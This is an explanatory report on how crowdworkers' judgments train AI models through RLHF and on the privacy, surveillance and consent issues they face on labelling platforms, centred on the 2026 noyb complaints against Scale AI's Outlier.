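# Privacy and consent of the crowdworkers whose judgments train AI models

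## How does a worker's judgment become a training signal?

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. It can then continue a sentence, but it makes a poor assistant. Developers make it a much better one by paying people to judge its answers and training it on those judgments. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce the kinds of answers that people have judged better. Some of these people are crowdworkers who pick up small tasks online, and others are programmers, writers or scientists on hourly contracts. In this report, "worker" means anyone in either group.

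Most crowdworkers work through a labelling platform, a company that recruits workers, gives them tasks and sells the results to AI developers. Platforms collect workers' identity documents, face scans, images of their screens and scores for the quality of their work, largely to keep fraud and sloppy work out of the data. But workers who know they are being identified and scored may stop reporting what they think. Both concerns depend on what happens to a single judgment once it is recorded.

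### Following one comparison

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected just over 40,000 comparisons of AI models' answers for the chipmaker NVIDIA, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* describes the process in enough detail to follow one comparison from start to finish.

Recruitment came first. Scale AI, a large labelling platform, supplied workers for general, science and programming questions, and a second vendor, Translated, did so for thirteen languages other than English. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Science questions required a relevant degree, and programming questions required experience as a software engineer. A platform that promises workers with degrees has to confirm who holds them, so it collects identity data before the worker has judged anything. Identity verification, usually a check of official documents and a face scan, also happens at this stage.

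Monitoring can also start at recruitment. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a feature on a Chinese news site, describes how Mercor, a platform for professional workers, recruited a former content marketer. It calls her by the pseudonym Katya because she feared reprisals. Katya spoke to an AI interviewer with her camera on. The job offer then required a contract, a background check and monitoring software on her computer. Such software produces behavioural traces, records of how someone did a task, such as timing, clicks, keystrokes or screen images.

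Many projects then set a qualification test, and its result is the worker's first quality score. To label data for *HPSv3* (2025), a model that predicts how much people will like an image, candidates had to agree with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs of images. *PLLuM* (2025), a paper on a family of Polish language models, describes a similar test, which admitted people to live work only if their ratings agreed closely enough with expert labels.

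The NVIDIA worker read a conversation, compared two answers from different models and chose one of seven options. Six formed a scale from "response 1 is much better" (−3) to "response 2 is much better" (+3), with no zero for a tie. The seventh was for cases where neither answer was valid. The worker also wrote a justification of 10 to 50 words. Workers could search the web but could not use AI tools. A platform can hardly enforce the ban on AI tools without watching how people work or inspecting what they write, so this is one obvious use for behavioural traces.

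Platforms also test workers as they go, often with gold questions, which are tasks whose answers the requester has set in advance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends flagging anyone whose accuracy on these questions falls below a threshold.

Three to five people independently judged each NVIDIA comparison. Wang and colleagues kept the three judgments closest to one another, and discarded the whole comparison if those three lay more than two points apart. Otherwise, they averaged the three and rounded the result. Suppose four workers answer 2, 2, 1 and −3. The rule drops the −3, the others average 1.67, and the final score is 2, meaning response 2 is better. The −3 is dropped whether the fourth worker was careless or was the only one to notice a factual error. Agreement among the remaining judgments was high (a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), though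 part of that agreement comes from the filtering.

What remains is a preference label, a recorded choice between two answers to the same prompt.

### From labels to rewards

Developers use preference labels to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, sets out the standard version, which rests on the Bradley-Terry model of choice. Each answer has a reward r, and the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between the two rewards:

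P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. Training adjusts the rewards to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible under this formula. If 100 workers compare A with B and 60 choose A, the best fit is the gap at which the formula gives 0.6, which is rA − rB = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. A 90/10 split gives a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2. Only the gap affects the probabilities, so adding 10 to every reward changes none of them.

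The language model then writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Workers take no part in this last step. A standard reward model receives only the prompt and the answer, so it has no information about the workers. Identity data, behavioural traces and quality scores affect training earlier, when they are used to decide who may label and whose labels are kept.

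The formula has no term for the person who chose. A 60/40 split can come from 100 people who barely care, or from 60 who firmly prefer A and 40 who firmly prefer B, and the reward gap is 0.41 either way. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) argues that reward functions originated in fields with clear goals, such as control engineering, and fit poorly when one function has to represent many people's desires.

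### Why each worker keeps a code

A developer has to know which labels came from the same person to tell whether workers disagree with each other or are each indifferent between the options. A persistent code for each worker links that person's labels. It also lets the developer estimate how reliable each worker is and remove every label from someone who turns out to have used a bot.

One common way to make that estimate is the Dawid-Skene model, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists alongside majority voting. The procedure starts with a provisional answer to every item, such as the majority's, and calculates how often each worker matches those answers. It then gives the more reliable workers more weight, recomputes the answers, and repeats until nothing changes. In the simplest case, with two equally likely options and a worker who is right with probability p, the proper weight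 is ln(p/(1−p)). A worker who is right nine times in ten gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right six times in ten gets 0.41, so the first outvotes five of the second. Calculating these weights requires each label to carry its worker's code.

None of this arithmetic needs a name, only a code that stays the same from task to task. That is why it matters which promise a platform makes:

- A label is anonymous if nobody can link it to a person.
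- A label is pseudonymous if it is linked to a code, such as "worker 4172".
- A label is confidential if the holder can link it to a person but promises not to disclose the link.

The same label can be pseudonymous to an AI developer, who sees only a code such as "worker 4172", and confidential at the platform, which keeps that worker's passport scan. A platform that pays by the task can seldom offer true anonymity, because it has to know whom to pay for each task.

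### Whose judgment does the task ask for?

Dawid-Skene assumes that every item has a right answer, but whether it does depends on the task. Workers choose the answer they prefer in an opinion task and the answer that better fits somebody else's rules in a guideline task, though the two tasks can look identical on the screen.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers should choose their checks according to the role workers play. If workers are extending the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, developers can reasonably compare workers' labels with the designers' own and remove workers who diverge too much. If workers represent a wider public, neither practice is appropriate, because their disagreement is part of what the developer set out to learn. Coyne also identifies a third role, in which workers supply evidence about facts, such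 as whether a statement is true, and agreement is a reasonable check.

Early projects differed in how much they left to workers' own judgment. Workers on InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, mostly followed guidelines. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of developers' own documents, counts 40 contractors, whom OpenAI screened partly for agreement with its researchers. Anthropic's crowdworkers that year could interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and the company did not filter them by agreement. Coyne finds that neither project kept to its approach consistently. OpenAI asked for "helpful, truthful, and harmless" answers without specifying whose understanding of those words should count, and Anthropic discussed hard cases with its workers in a chat channel, which made their judgments less independent.

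The confusion persists in the *HPSv3* project, which imposed no fixed standard on its main task, on the grounds that preference is subjective, but admitted only people who had already agreed with the artists. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which describes a dataset meant to capture differing opinions, seems to handle this better because it used attention tests, which can catch workers who are not reading without penalising unusual tastes. These tests made up 9.4 per cent of the training tasks, and a queue of work could move on to the main collection only after workers had passed at least 85 per cent of them.

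A worker's preferences may partly reflect where they work. Wang and colleagues found that Scale AI's workers tended to give firm verdicts, while Translated's more often chose "slightly better". They suspect that the vendors may train workers to answer this way, explicitly or implicitly, although the multilingual prompts may also have been easier. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional workers follow the instructions or their own values.

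### How a label can fail

An honest label reports what the worker judges to be true or better, depending on the task. When the task is to apply guidelines, an honest label may go against the worker's own taste. Labels fall short of honesty in three ways, and each distorts the 60/40 example differently.

A careless label comes from a worker who did not read or think. If 20 of the 100 workers click at random, A's share drops from 60 percent to about 58 percent. The reward model still ranks A above B, but the reward gap shrinks from 0.41 to 0.32.

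A label is strategic when a reward or penalty influences the worker's choice. Suppose 20 workers choose B because they expect it to match the answer key, regardless of their own view. If the other 80 still split 60/40 in favor of A, A gets 48 votes and the gap turns slightly negative, at −0.08. The reward model then wrongly ranks B above A. Gold questions will not expose these workers, because they are trying to match the key.

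A worker withholds a label when she has a view but skips the item, and softens one when she states her view more mildly than she holds it. Softening can remove the view from the data entirely, because developers often discard weak preferences. Chalkidis notes that Anthropic's 2022 project left out every comparison in which the worker had chosen the weakest grade of preference. Under that rule, if 20 of the 60 people who prefer A soften their answer to the weakest grade, the result is a tie at 40 votes each. Withholding and softening are both failures of candour, the willingness to report views, experiences or doubts that might be unwelcome. They are probably the hardest failures to detect, because the data doesn't show what the worker left out.

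### The work in 2026

AI models now produce many of the labels. Lambert puts the cost of one human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and that of a label from a strong model at less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he considers human labels noisy but not very biased, and AI labels consistent but biased. This difference is a large part of the case for still paying people, but that case depends on workers' errors being independent. If scoring or surveillance pushes many workers in the same direction, averaging their labels will not remove the error, and human labels lose some of their advantage.

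People and models also work together. In an experiment for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the same annotators labelled three comparable sets of data under different conditions. Guidelines and a description of what each prompt called for improved the reward model by 1.1 points over its starting version. The full protocol, which also let annotators use search engines and leading AI models, improved it by 3.2 points. Consulting a chatbot was part of the protocol in this project but against the rules in NVIDIA's, so a behavioural trace that shows a worker with a chatbot open is hard to interpret without knowing which rules applied.

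Much of the newer human work is writing rubrics, which are lists of criteria for marking answers to a particular prompt. A computer can check whether a program runs, but as 凤凰网 explains, no such test exists for a financial analysis or advertising copy, so AI companies pay professionals to spell out what good work looks like. Lambert's example is a prompt requesting five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. One criterion requires exactly five distinct artefacts and another requires engaging language. An AI judge can then apply the list to every answer the model tries. Models draft many rubrics too. On Katya's first project, several hundred people wrote prompts, ideal answers and detailed criteria for other workers to review, spending several hours on each task. Nobody told her whose model it was for. A rubric applies one person's judgment to many more answers than a click does, and it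 leaves a longer sample of that person's writing on file.

The workforce has changed along with the tasks. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, reports that platforms offer specialised professionals $100 an hour or more. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a mix of corporate staff facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a second job at night, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Mercor still recruits generalists as well. In a recruiting e-mail that Horgan (2026) reprints in *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?*, it offers work writing prompts and reference answers and grading model output.

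Developers disclose little about any of this. OpenAI published the demographics of its 40 InstructGPT contractors, but Chalkidis found that it gave no further information about its labellers for GPT-4 or later models. Anthropic confirms in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that workers on data platforms still select preferred answers, evaluate safety and carry out adversarial testing, or red-teaming, in which people try to make a model produce harmful output. In the card's one paragraph on these workers, Anthropic mentions fair pay and wellness standards but does not say what the platforms record about them.

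## What do labelling platforms record about their workers?

AI developers publish little about what labelling platforms record about their workers, so the details have to come from the platforms' own notices and from outside investigators. Both sources provide more on Outlier than on most platforms. Outlier belongs to Scale AI, which supplied many of the workers for NVIDIA's comparisons.

Freelancers on Scale's Outlier platform write prompts, rank chatbot answers and correct model output. Scale treats them as independent contractors and pays them by the task. *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, an October 2026 announcement by the Vienna-based privacy group noyb, puts their number at more than 900,000 and lists Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Google, Anthropic and the US government as customers. That list may be partly out of date, since Metz (2025), in *OpenAI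 is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*, reported that OpenAI was winding down its work with Scale days after Meta invested billions of dollars in the company. Meta is now both a customer and a 49 per cent owner of Scale, which keeps the workers' files.

Outlier collects data through face checks, trackers in its web pages and a tool that captures the worker's screen. These systems are separate, so a promise about one does not cover the others. Scale acknowledges all three in its own documents, at least in outline. The dispute is mostly about how much data the systems collect and whether workers had a real choice.

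### The study and the complaints

In October 2026, DiPLab and Reversing.Works published *Surveillance at Scale*, a study of how Outlier gathers data on European workers. DiPLab researches the working conditions of the people behind AI, and Reversing.Works is a collective that does technical analysis for trade union campaigns. Carrer (2026), in *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* ("Exploited and under surveillance"), reports that the study draws on interviews with 35 workers, most of whom have university degrees. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints*, published a summary written by ChatGPT that lists the study's sources as about 35 interviews across 13 countries, web traffic from 11 workers, and 94 instruction manuals for particular tasks.

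The researchers planned from the start to take the results to court. *AI Workers' rights litigation*, a conference abstract by Le Bonniec and Casilli from an earlier stage of the project, describes a plan to interview workers and collect internal training documents, then look for data collection that might break the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and finally bring a series of legal actions. A team with that aim has little reason to report what a platform does properly, and 35 people who agreed to talk cannot represent 900,000. Both points weaken the study as a description of the typical Outlier worker. They matter less for the technical part, because whether a traffic log contains a request to TikTok doesn't depend on the researchers' aims or on whom they interviewed.

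On 27 October 2026, noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, each on behalf of one worker. Two went to the Austrian data protection authority and one each to the French, Italian and Dutch authorities. Rijo (2026) reports in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* that in all five, noyb accuses Scale of putting advertising and analytics trackers on workers' devices, making workers repeat biometric identity checks, and leaving their requests for their own data unanswered. noyb wants the regulators to fine Scale. It also wants them to examine how Outlier assigns tasks, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance of Outlier* (2026), which relays a Reuters report.

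Scale told The Register, a technology news site, that the claims are unfounded and inaccurate, and that it discloses its practices and requires contributors to consent to them. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) summarises a fuller defence that Scale gave Reuters. Scale said that verification and monitoring guard against fraud, keep clients' material confidential and make payments accurate. It added that workers switch on the screen recorder themselves, and that it neither sells their personal data nor uses it to train customers' models. As of 3 November, no regulator had found that Scale did anything wrong.

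### Face checks

Scale AI's privacy terms have only fairly recently mentioned measuring workers' faces. Outlier's *Privacy Policy* (2023), as last updated in July 2024, allowed the platform to ask for a government identity document "in certain instances" but did not mention measuring faces. Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which took effect that September and covers Outlier and two sister sites, allows Scale and its contractors to collect selfies, images of identity documents, and video or audio recordings, and to compute measurements of the worker's face from them. They may do this at sign-up "and at regular intervals thereafter". The contractor Scale names is Persona, an identity verification company. The March 2026 version, as Popular AI describes it, contains the same main elements.

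The measurements let software compare a worker's selfie with a passport photograph and with later selfies. The repeat checks are meant to confirm that the person doing the work is still the person who signed up. Workers in the noyb complaints object that the checks are invasive and that Outlier repeats them without explanation. Scale and the workers may agree on the facts, since Scale discloses that checks recur, but its 2025 policy does not specify how often they happen or what triggers them. Under the policy, workers may have an alternative to the face check "under certain circumstances", which it does not define.

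Two other clauses in the 2025 policy go beyond identity checks. Scale may use the same images and recordings to check a worker's skills, so one video could serve as both an identity check and an assessment. It may also collect what workers publish about their tasks on other platforms, which could include complaints about a project in a public forum.

Workers' identity data allegedly reaches AI companies. Carrer reports that the researchers' analysis shows Outlier's monitoring software sending data to third parties that include Anthropic, OpenAI and GroqCloud, a company that runs AI models for others. The allegation seems to rest at least partly on Persona's list of subprocessors, the outside firms that may handle data on its behalf. According to Hetzscholdt's summary, Persona lists all three for "Data Extraction and Analysis", but marks them as conditional and notes that not every firm on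 the list is involved in every service. The list shows that Persona could pass identity material to these companies, but not whether it passed on any Outlier worker's documents. Even if a company extracted text from a passport for Persona, that wouldn't mean it trained a model on the passport, and Persona's current policy rules out using personal data to train models.

### Trackers in the web page

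noyb's complaints name trackers from TikTok, LinkedIn, Facebook, Sprig and Datadog. The first three come from social networks, which sell advertising. Websites use Sprig to study how visitors use a product, and Datadog to find technical faults.

An advertising tracker, often called a pixel, is a small piece of code on a page. When a worker opens a page that contains LinkedIn's pixel, her browser sends a request to LinkedIn's servers, even if she clicks nothing. According to noyb, the data sent include IP addresses, identifiers and details of the page. An identifier that stays the same across visits lets the recipient connect them, and if it matches an identifier in a social media profile, the recipient may be able to attach a name. In noyb's announcement, its lawyer Lisa Steinfeld Leiser asks why LinkedIn or Facebook should know which tasks someone is working on.

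Since at least July 2024, Scale's policies have allowed it to share personal information with social media and advertising networks so it can advertise there. In the same clause, Scale disclaims any control over what the networks then do with the information. Scale can share data this way and still say that it does not sell workers' data, because a network can receive data without paying for it. Noyb alleges that an advertising pixel runs on the pages where people work. The policies do not explain why it would run there when Scale could confine it to the pages where it recruits workers.

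Session-replay scripts record far more than a pixel does. In *No boundaries*, Englehardt, Acar and Narayanan (2017) found that such scripts on ordinary websites collect keystrokes, mouse movements, scrolling and the entire contents of the pages someone visits. The script stores the page along with a timed list of the visitor's actions, which a player can later run against the page to reproduce the visit. The noyb complaints allege that trackers on Outlier similarly record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of an entire work session.

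In a preference task, the label holds only the worker's final choice, but a recording like that could also show her picking answer A, hesitating for two minutes and switching to B, or typing an objection into the justification box and deleting it before she submits. A cautious worker would keep such doubts to herself, even if a more candid one would report them. There is no evidence that anyone at Scale or its customers has looked at replays to find these doubts, but workers who know about the recording cannot be sure that nobody has.

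Press accounts give different numbers of trackers because they count different things. Carrer reports 16, which is the study's count of programs that Outlier uses to monitor workers, including systems that record biometric data. Bot Mutiny reports "up to 19", a figure from the complaints for the maximum number of trackers that follow people while they work. Neither number means that every worker's browser contacted that many companies.

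### What a traffic log can prove

The technical evidence in the complaints consists largely of HAR (HTTP Archive) files. A HAR file is a log, exported from a browser, of the requests the browser made while pages were open. It shows where and when each request was sent, and often what it contained. If a log shows a request to TikTok that was made while a task page was open and contained the page's address, that is strong evidence that the browser sent TikTok the address.

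The log tracks data only until they leave the browser, so it cannot show how long TikTok keeps them, whether anyone combines them with a profile, or whether Scale sends another copy directly from its own servers. It also omits programs that run outside the browser, and it may not show what the worker had agreed to beforehand. According to Hetzscholdt's summary, Outlier's cookie policy offers workers a choice about analytics and advertising cookies, so a regulator would need Scale's consent records to establish whether a given tracker ran against a worker's wishes.

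The small sample is another limit. Logs from 11 workers can prove that a tracker ran in those browsers on those days, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many of the 900,000 it affected, because a website can load different trackers in different countries and change them from week to week.

### Screen capture

According to Popular AI's summary of a Scale notice dated 19 August 2026, Scale's screen-monitoring tool takes an image of the worker's screen about once a minute on projects that require it and, in some circumstances, records video. A 40-hour week of monitored work would produce about 2,400 images. The images can include other browser tabs, notifications, personal material and information about third parties, such as the sender of a message that appears on the screen.

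According to the notice, the tool does not capture webcam footage, microphone audio, or keystrokes beyond what is visible on the screen. The notice does not contradict noyb's allegation about keystrokes, which concerns the trackers in the web page. A worker who reads only the notice could reasonably conclude that nobody logs her typing.

The worker starts the tool herself, and the browser prompts her to choose which screen or window to share. If she refuses, she cannot start or continue paid sessions on that project, but she can still take work that Scale does not monitor. How much choice she has depends on how much unmonitored work is available, and Outlier's supply of tasks is erratic.

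Scale's systems look for violations automatically, and a finding can lead to a suspended account or withheld pay. In severe cases, a single image can be enough. Images taken once a minute can show a chatbot that was open for two seconds and miss one that was open for fifty, and they give no context for either.

In April 2026, before the August notice, Outlier workers told The Guardian that the company constantly monitored them through Hubstaff, a time-tracking program that can take screenshots of the websites they visit. A source at Scale replied that the company used Hubstaff to make sure people were paid correctly, not to "actively monitor" them. Both accounts could be true, since Hubstaff could take screenshots without anyone looking at them that day. Someone could still look at them later, and the worker would have no way of knowing.

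Other platforms' policies allow more monitoring than Outlier's tool does. Invisible Technologies recruits contractors for AI training through a site called Meridial. The company's *Privacy Policy* (2026), in force since March, allows it to record the full screen as continuous video, including every visible application. It may also use the worker's camera to collect facial geometry, track her eyes and detect whether she is present. Some projects require a webcam. Invisible also measures mouse and keyboard activity, logs which applications the worker uses, and checks her computer for prohibited automation software. It notifies workers during this collection and displays an indicator while recording the screen.

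Eye tracking extends monitoring to how workers make their judgments. Invisible says one purpose is to make sure that workers genuinely engage with the task materials. In a comparison task, eye data could in principle indicate whether a worker had read both answers before choosing. Invisible promises a human review before it closes an account or finds someone guilty of fraud, which gives some protection to workers who read quickly or look away to think.

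Katya's job offer from Mercor also required monitoring software. These three companies suggest that close monitoring of paid AI trainers is not unique to Outlier, but they are too few to represent the industry. A privacy policy also describes what a platform reserves the right to do, which may be more than it does on any given project.

### Who can see the records

Developers need only a code for each worker, but the platforms' policies allow them to share much more. In July 2024 Outlier's policy allowed it to share personal information with customers to show that it had confirmed a worker's identity. By September 2025 Scale had added matching workers to projects as a purpose and listed what customers might receive: name, location, biography, education, languages, qualifications and other information from the worker's résumé or activity on the site. The policy also allows customers to receive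 the content that workers submit for their tasks.

Together, those two permissions would let a customer hold a worker's name alongside her answers. Scale may in practice identify workers to developers only by code, but its policy does not commit it to that, so workers have no guarantee that their preferences are pseudonymous to the developer.

Invisible's policy allows it to give clients a contractor's name, contact details and work product, as well as screen recordings and biometric monitoring data if the client's contract calls for them. But in the same policy, Invisible assures workers that only its own designated quality and compliance staff can access screen recordings. These statements seem to conflict when a client has asked for the recordings.

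Carrer reports that the DiPLab study found that an automated system on Outlier assigns tasks using data on workers' performance and behaviour. Scale's 2025 policy is consistent with this, since it lets Scale use records of a worker's activity to suggest tasks to her and to find customers "the most qualified individuals". How the system weighs speed, accuracy or a flagged screenshot is not public.

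Outlier releases tasks in batches that appear to many people at once, and a worker claims one by clicking on it. Time spent waiting for tasks is unpaid. Interviewees described limits of around twenty minutes per task, with half pay for anyone who ran over. A former worker whom Carrer calls Clara recalled finishing each task as fast as she could and starting the next, because otherwise others would take the work. The time a worker takes is behavioural data, and here it also affects pay. Under a twenty-minute limit, a careful reader who needs 25 minutes to compare two long answers earns half as much for the task as a colleague who skims them in 19.

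A traffic log cannot show how Scale uses these records internally, but a request for one's own data might. According to Hetzscholdt's summary, workers in the complaints sent such requests partly to learn whether automated decisions affected them. noyb says four people asked and received no answer. This may be the easiest of noyb's allegations to check, since it depends on whether dated messages received a reply.

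### How long the records last

The table lists the retention periods in the two companies' documents. The Outlier figures for screen capture come from Popular AI's account of the August notice, and the others come from Scale's 2025 policy.

| Record | Outlier | Meridial |
|---|---|---|
| Face measurements from identity checks | Up to two years after the worker's last interaction | Up to three years after the last interaction |
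| Identity documents, selfies and recordings | No fixed limit; as long as Scale's purposes require | Up to three years after the last interaction |
| Still images of the screen | Seven days, unless Scale selects them for an investigation | No separate rule |
| Screen video | Up to 90 days, with exceptions | 14 days after the task, or longer for an investigation or dispute |
| Face and eye data from the webcam during tasks | The screen tool does not collect them | 14 days after the task, or longer for an investigation |
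| Activity logs | No fixed limit | Up to three years after the last interaction |

Platforms delete images of what a worker was doing fairly quickly, but they can keep material that identifies her for years. Scale's two-year limit on keeping face measurements starts at the worker's last interaction, so someone who works on Outlier for five years could have measurements on file for seven. In the 2025 policy, that limit applies only to the data Scale derives from a worker's face. The passport image and the selfie fall under a general clause that gives no specific period. A stolen passport scan is useful to any fraudster, whereas stolen face measurements may be hard to use outside the system that made them. Mercor suffered a data breach in March 2026, so workers have some reason to ask what their platform still holds.

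Most of these retention periods are longer when a platform suspects a worker of misconduct. Invisible may keep data connected with bans, security incidents and investigations indefinitely, except for biometric monitoring data, which it may keep for at most one year after the purpose has ended. Scale can keep any screen image that it selects for an investigation. If a worker learns of a penalty two weeks after the session that caused it, Scale may still have the image that counted against her but may already have deleted the ordinary ones from the minutes before and after, which might have explained it.

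## What have the workers agreed to, and does telling them more change their answers?

Scale AI has answered the complaints against it partly by saying that it requires workers to consent to its practices. In research ethics, agreement counts as informed consent only if the person has the information relevant to the decision, understands it, is free to refuse, and can withdraw later. (Consent is also one of the legal bases for processing personal data, and the law has its own tests for it.) Ordinary platform terms meet some of these conditions better than others.

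### What workers know and what refusing costs

A worker who reads Scale's policy will learn what kinds of data the company may collect, but not how often it will check her face or how its records affect the tasks she gets. She may not know what the work is for either. Dias (2026) spent a year mapping labelling platforms as a journalist, and reports in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* that many projects she found had only a nickname and a short description. One, "Spoofy Doo", paid people in Egypt $50 to record videos that imitated security-camera footage, and Dias could not find out who wanted the videos.

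Documents make it harder to judge whether workers understand the terms. If noyb is right about the trackers on Outlier, even a worker who has read the whole screen-monitoring notice may be wrong about whether anyone records her typing. Platforms already test workers' understanding of task guidelines, and they could also test their understanding of the privacy terms with a few questions before the first session.

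How free a worker is to refuse depends on what other work they have. Someone who turns down Outlier's screen monitoring loses access only to the monitored project. That is a small loss for a salaried programmer working a second job at night, but it is a week's income for someone whose only available tasks that week are monitored. The platform records the same click from both workers.

Dias reports that data work in Brazil pays less than $2 an hour on average. Dias also describes a project that offered Brazilians $9 for ten photographs and ten five-second videos of their own identity documents, without telling them where the images would end up. The $9 was at least four and a half hours' average pay for what was probably a short job. Americans got $25 for the same set, and Indians, Filipinos and Mexicans got $7. The more a person needs the money, the less we can tell from her agreement whether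 she minds, though a good offer isn't coercion and some of those who accepted may have been glad of the money.

### Taking a label back

A worker can stop at any time, but she can't always withdraw the labels she has already given. While a label is in a dataset, the developer can delete it if it carries a code that links it to her. If the labels are truly anonymous, which is the strongest privacy a developer can promise, she can't withdraw them because nobody can tell which ones are hers.

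Deleting the label's record after it has trained a reward model does not change the model. To remove the label's influence, the developer would have to retrain the reward model without it, then retrain the language model using the new reward model. Hardly any developer would do this for one person, and the effect would be tiny. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 workers preferred answer A, which gave a reward gap of 0.41. If one of the 60 withdraws, the gap becomes ln(59/40), or about 0.39. Withdrawing a rubric could matter much more, since one person's criteria may have been used to score thousands of answers.

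A platform could keep a promise to exclude a worker's labels from future training, unlink them from her name, and delete her scans and recordings. The promise would not require changing models already trained on those labels. Scale and Invisible promise less for face measurements, which they can keep for up to two or three years after a worker quits.

### Are workers research subjects?

Before a university study begins, a committee usually checks its arrangements for consent. In the United States these committees are called institutional review boards, and they apply federal regulations known as the Common Rule. The regulations protect "human subjects", and researchers disagree about whether people who label data are human subjects.

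Under the Common Rule, a human subject is a living individual "about whom" a researcher obtains information through intervention or interaction with them, and then uses, studies or analyses it. The definition also covers people whose identifiable private information is used in research, even if the researcher never contacts them. The rule applies only to research, which it defines as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge.

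Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Fair Pay*, lean towards counting crowdworkers as human subjects. They point out that crowdworkers fill so many roles in machine learning that it is hard to separate data about them from data that merely come from them. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2023), in *Resolving the Human-subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, read that paper as suggesting that all crowdworkers are human subjects. They disagree, because they think researchers can usually tell the two kinds of data apart.

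Their clear cases include a 2015 experiment by Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea, who asked each crowdworker to write seven truths and seven plausible lies. The researchers also recorded the workers' ages and genders and analysed how deception varied with these traits. The workers are human subjects because both the data and the finding are about them.

By contrast, the workers whom DeYoung and colleagues hired to annotate text were assisting the research team. Zaidan and colleagues had done the same task themselves years earlier, and they were not the subjects of their own study. Kaushik and colleagues argue that the task should get the same classification whoever does it. If doing this annotation made someone a subject, nearly everyone who works in a laboratory would be one too.

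The argument works for the task, but less well for the conditions around it. Researchers who label their own data don't submit a face scan first or risk their pay over a screenshot. Kaushik and colleagues accept that people who are not research subjects can face such risks, and note that employers often hold background checks and other sensitive records. They would protect workers through labour and workplace-safety rules. That is a coherent answer for employees, but platforms treat most crowdworkers as independent contractors, who have few labour rights. A worker can easily end up with neither the protections of a research subject nor those of an employee.

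Whether preference labelling counts as human-subjects research may depend on the university. Whittier College advises that interviewing students about cafeteria menus may not count, because the questions are about things, not people. Choosing the better of two chatbot answers looks similar. Loyola University asks whether researchers will publish the data and whether they interact with people to collect it, so the same labelling project could well count there.

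A later analysis can also turn data from workers into data about them. For *A View From Somewhere*, Andrews, Joniak and Xiang (2023) collected 638,180 judgments from 1,645 workers, who looked at three faces at a time and picked the one least like the other two. The researchers attached the worker's identifier, age, nationality, ancestry and gender identity to every judgment. They then trained a model that learns how much weight each worker gives to each of the features that make faces look alike, so the judgments measured the workers as well as labeling the faces. The workers had consented to this use of their study data. A standard reward model does not learn individual workers' tastes, but a developer who wanted to model them could start from the same preference labels, as long as each label carried a code for the worker who gave it.

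Red-teaming raises the same problem in a more uncomfortable form. Xu and colleagues (2020) paid crowdworkers to provoke unsafe replies from a chatbot, and also drew up a taxonomy of offensive language. The workers wrote abuse because the job required it, but someone with the data could still try to work out which workers were most inclined to each kind of abuse, or best at it.

Kaushik and colleagues also describe a loophole. The Common Rule's first clause applies when the same study both obtains and analyses the information. One team can therefore collect labels, replace names with codes and publish the dataset, and a second team can study the people behind the codes, possibly without either needing a review. Geva and colleagues (2019) studied workers this way, training models on published datasets to predict which worker had written which item. Kaushik and colleagues would add the word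 "releases" to the rule, so that the first team would need approval.

Review boards exempt much low-risk research, but researchers can't declare themselves exempt. *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021) was published after a check with New York University's board, which confirmed that building crowdsourced language datasets was exempt from its oversight, even when the work involved experiments on collection methods. Kaushik and colleagues regard experiments that randomly assign workers to different methods as clearly human-subjects research, because they measure the workers' performance.

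The dispute does not arise for most paid labelling. The Common Rule binds only institutions that take federal money or have agreed to follow it, and a company training a commercial product is usually not doing research as the rule defines it. A freelancer on Outlier must rely on the platform's terms and any other laws that apply to her.

### What published papers disclose

Even researchers who publish their work rarely mention consent. Hawkins and Mittelstadt (2023), in *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*, searched the accepted papers of two leading AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, for terms such as "annotator" and "Mechanical Turk". They read the matches and kept the papers that had collected new data from crowdworkers. For comparison, they examined AI and psychology papers in Springer journals, and papers from CHI, a conference on how people use computers.

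| Venue | Years | Papers | Ethics review | Pay | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 2018–22 | 128 | 5% | 10% | 3% |
| NeurIPS | 2018–21 | 143 | 10% | 24% | 8% |
| Springer AI journals | 2018–21 | 275 | 11% | 22% | 11% |
| CHI | 2022 | 66 | 42% | 74% | 41% |
| Springer psychology journals | 2021 | 268 | 72% | 65% | 72% |

The percentages are the shares of papers that disclose each item. They don't measure how many workers consented, because a team may have asked for consent without reporting it.

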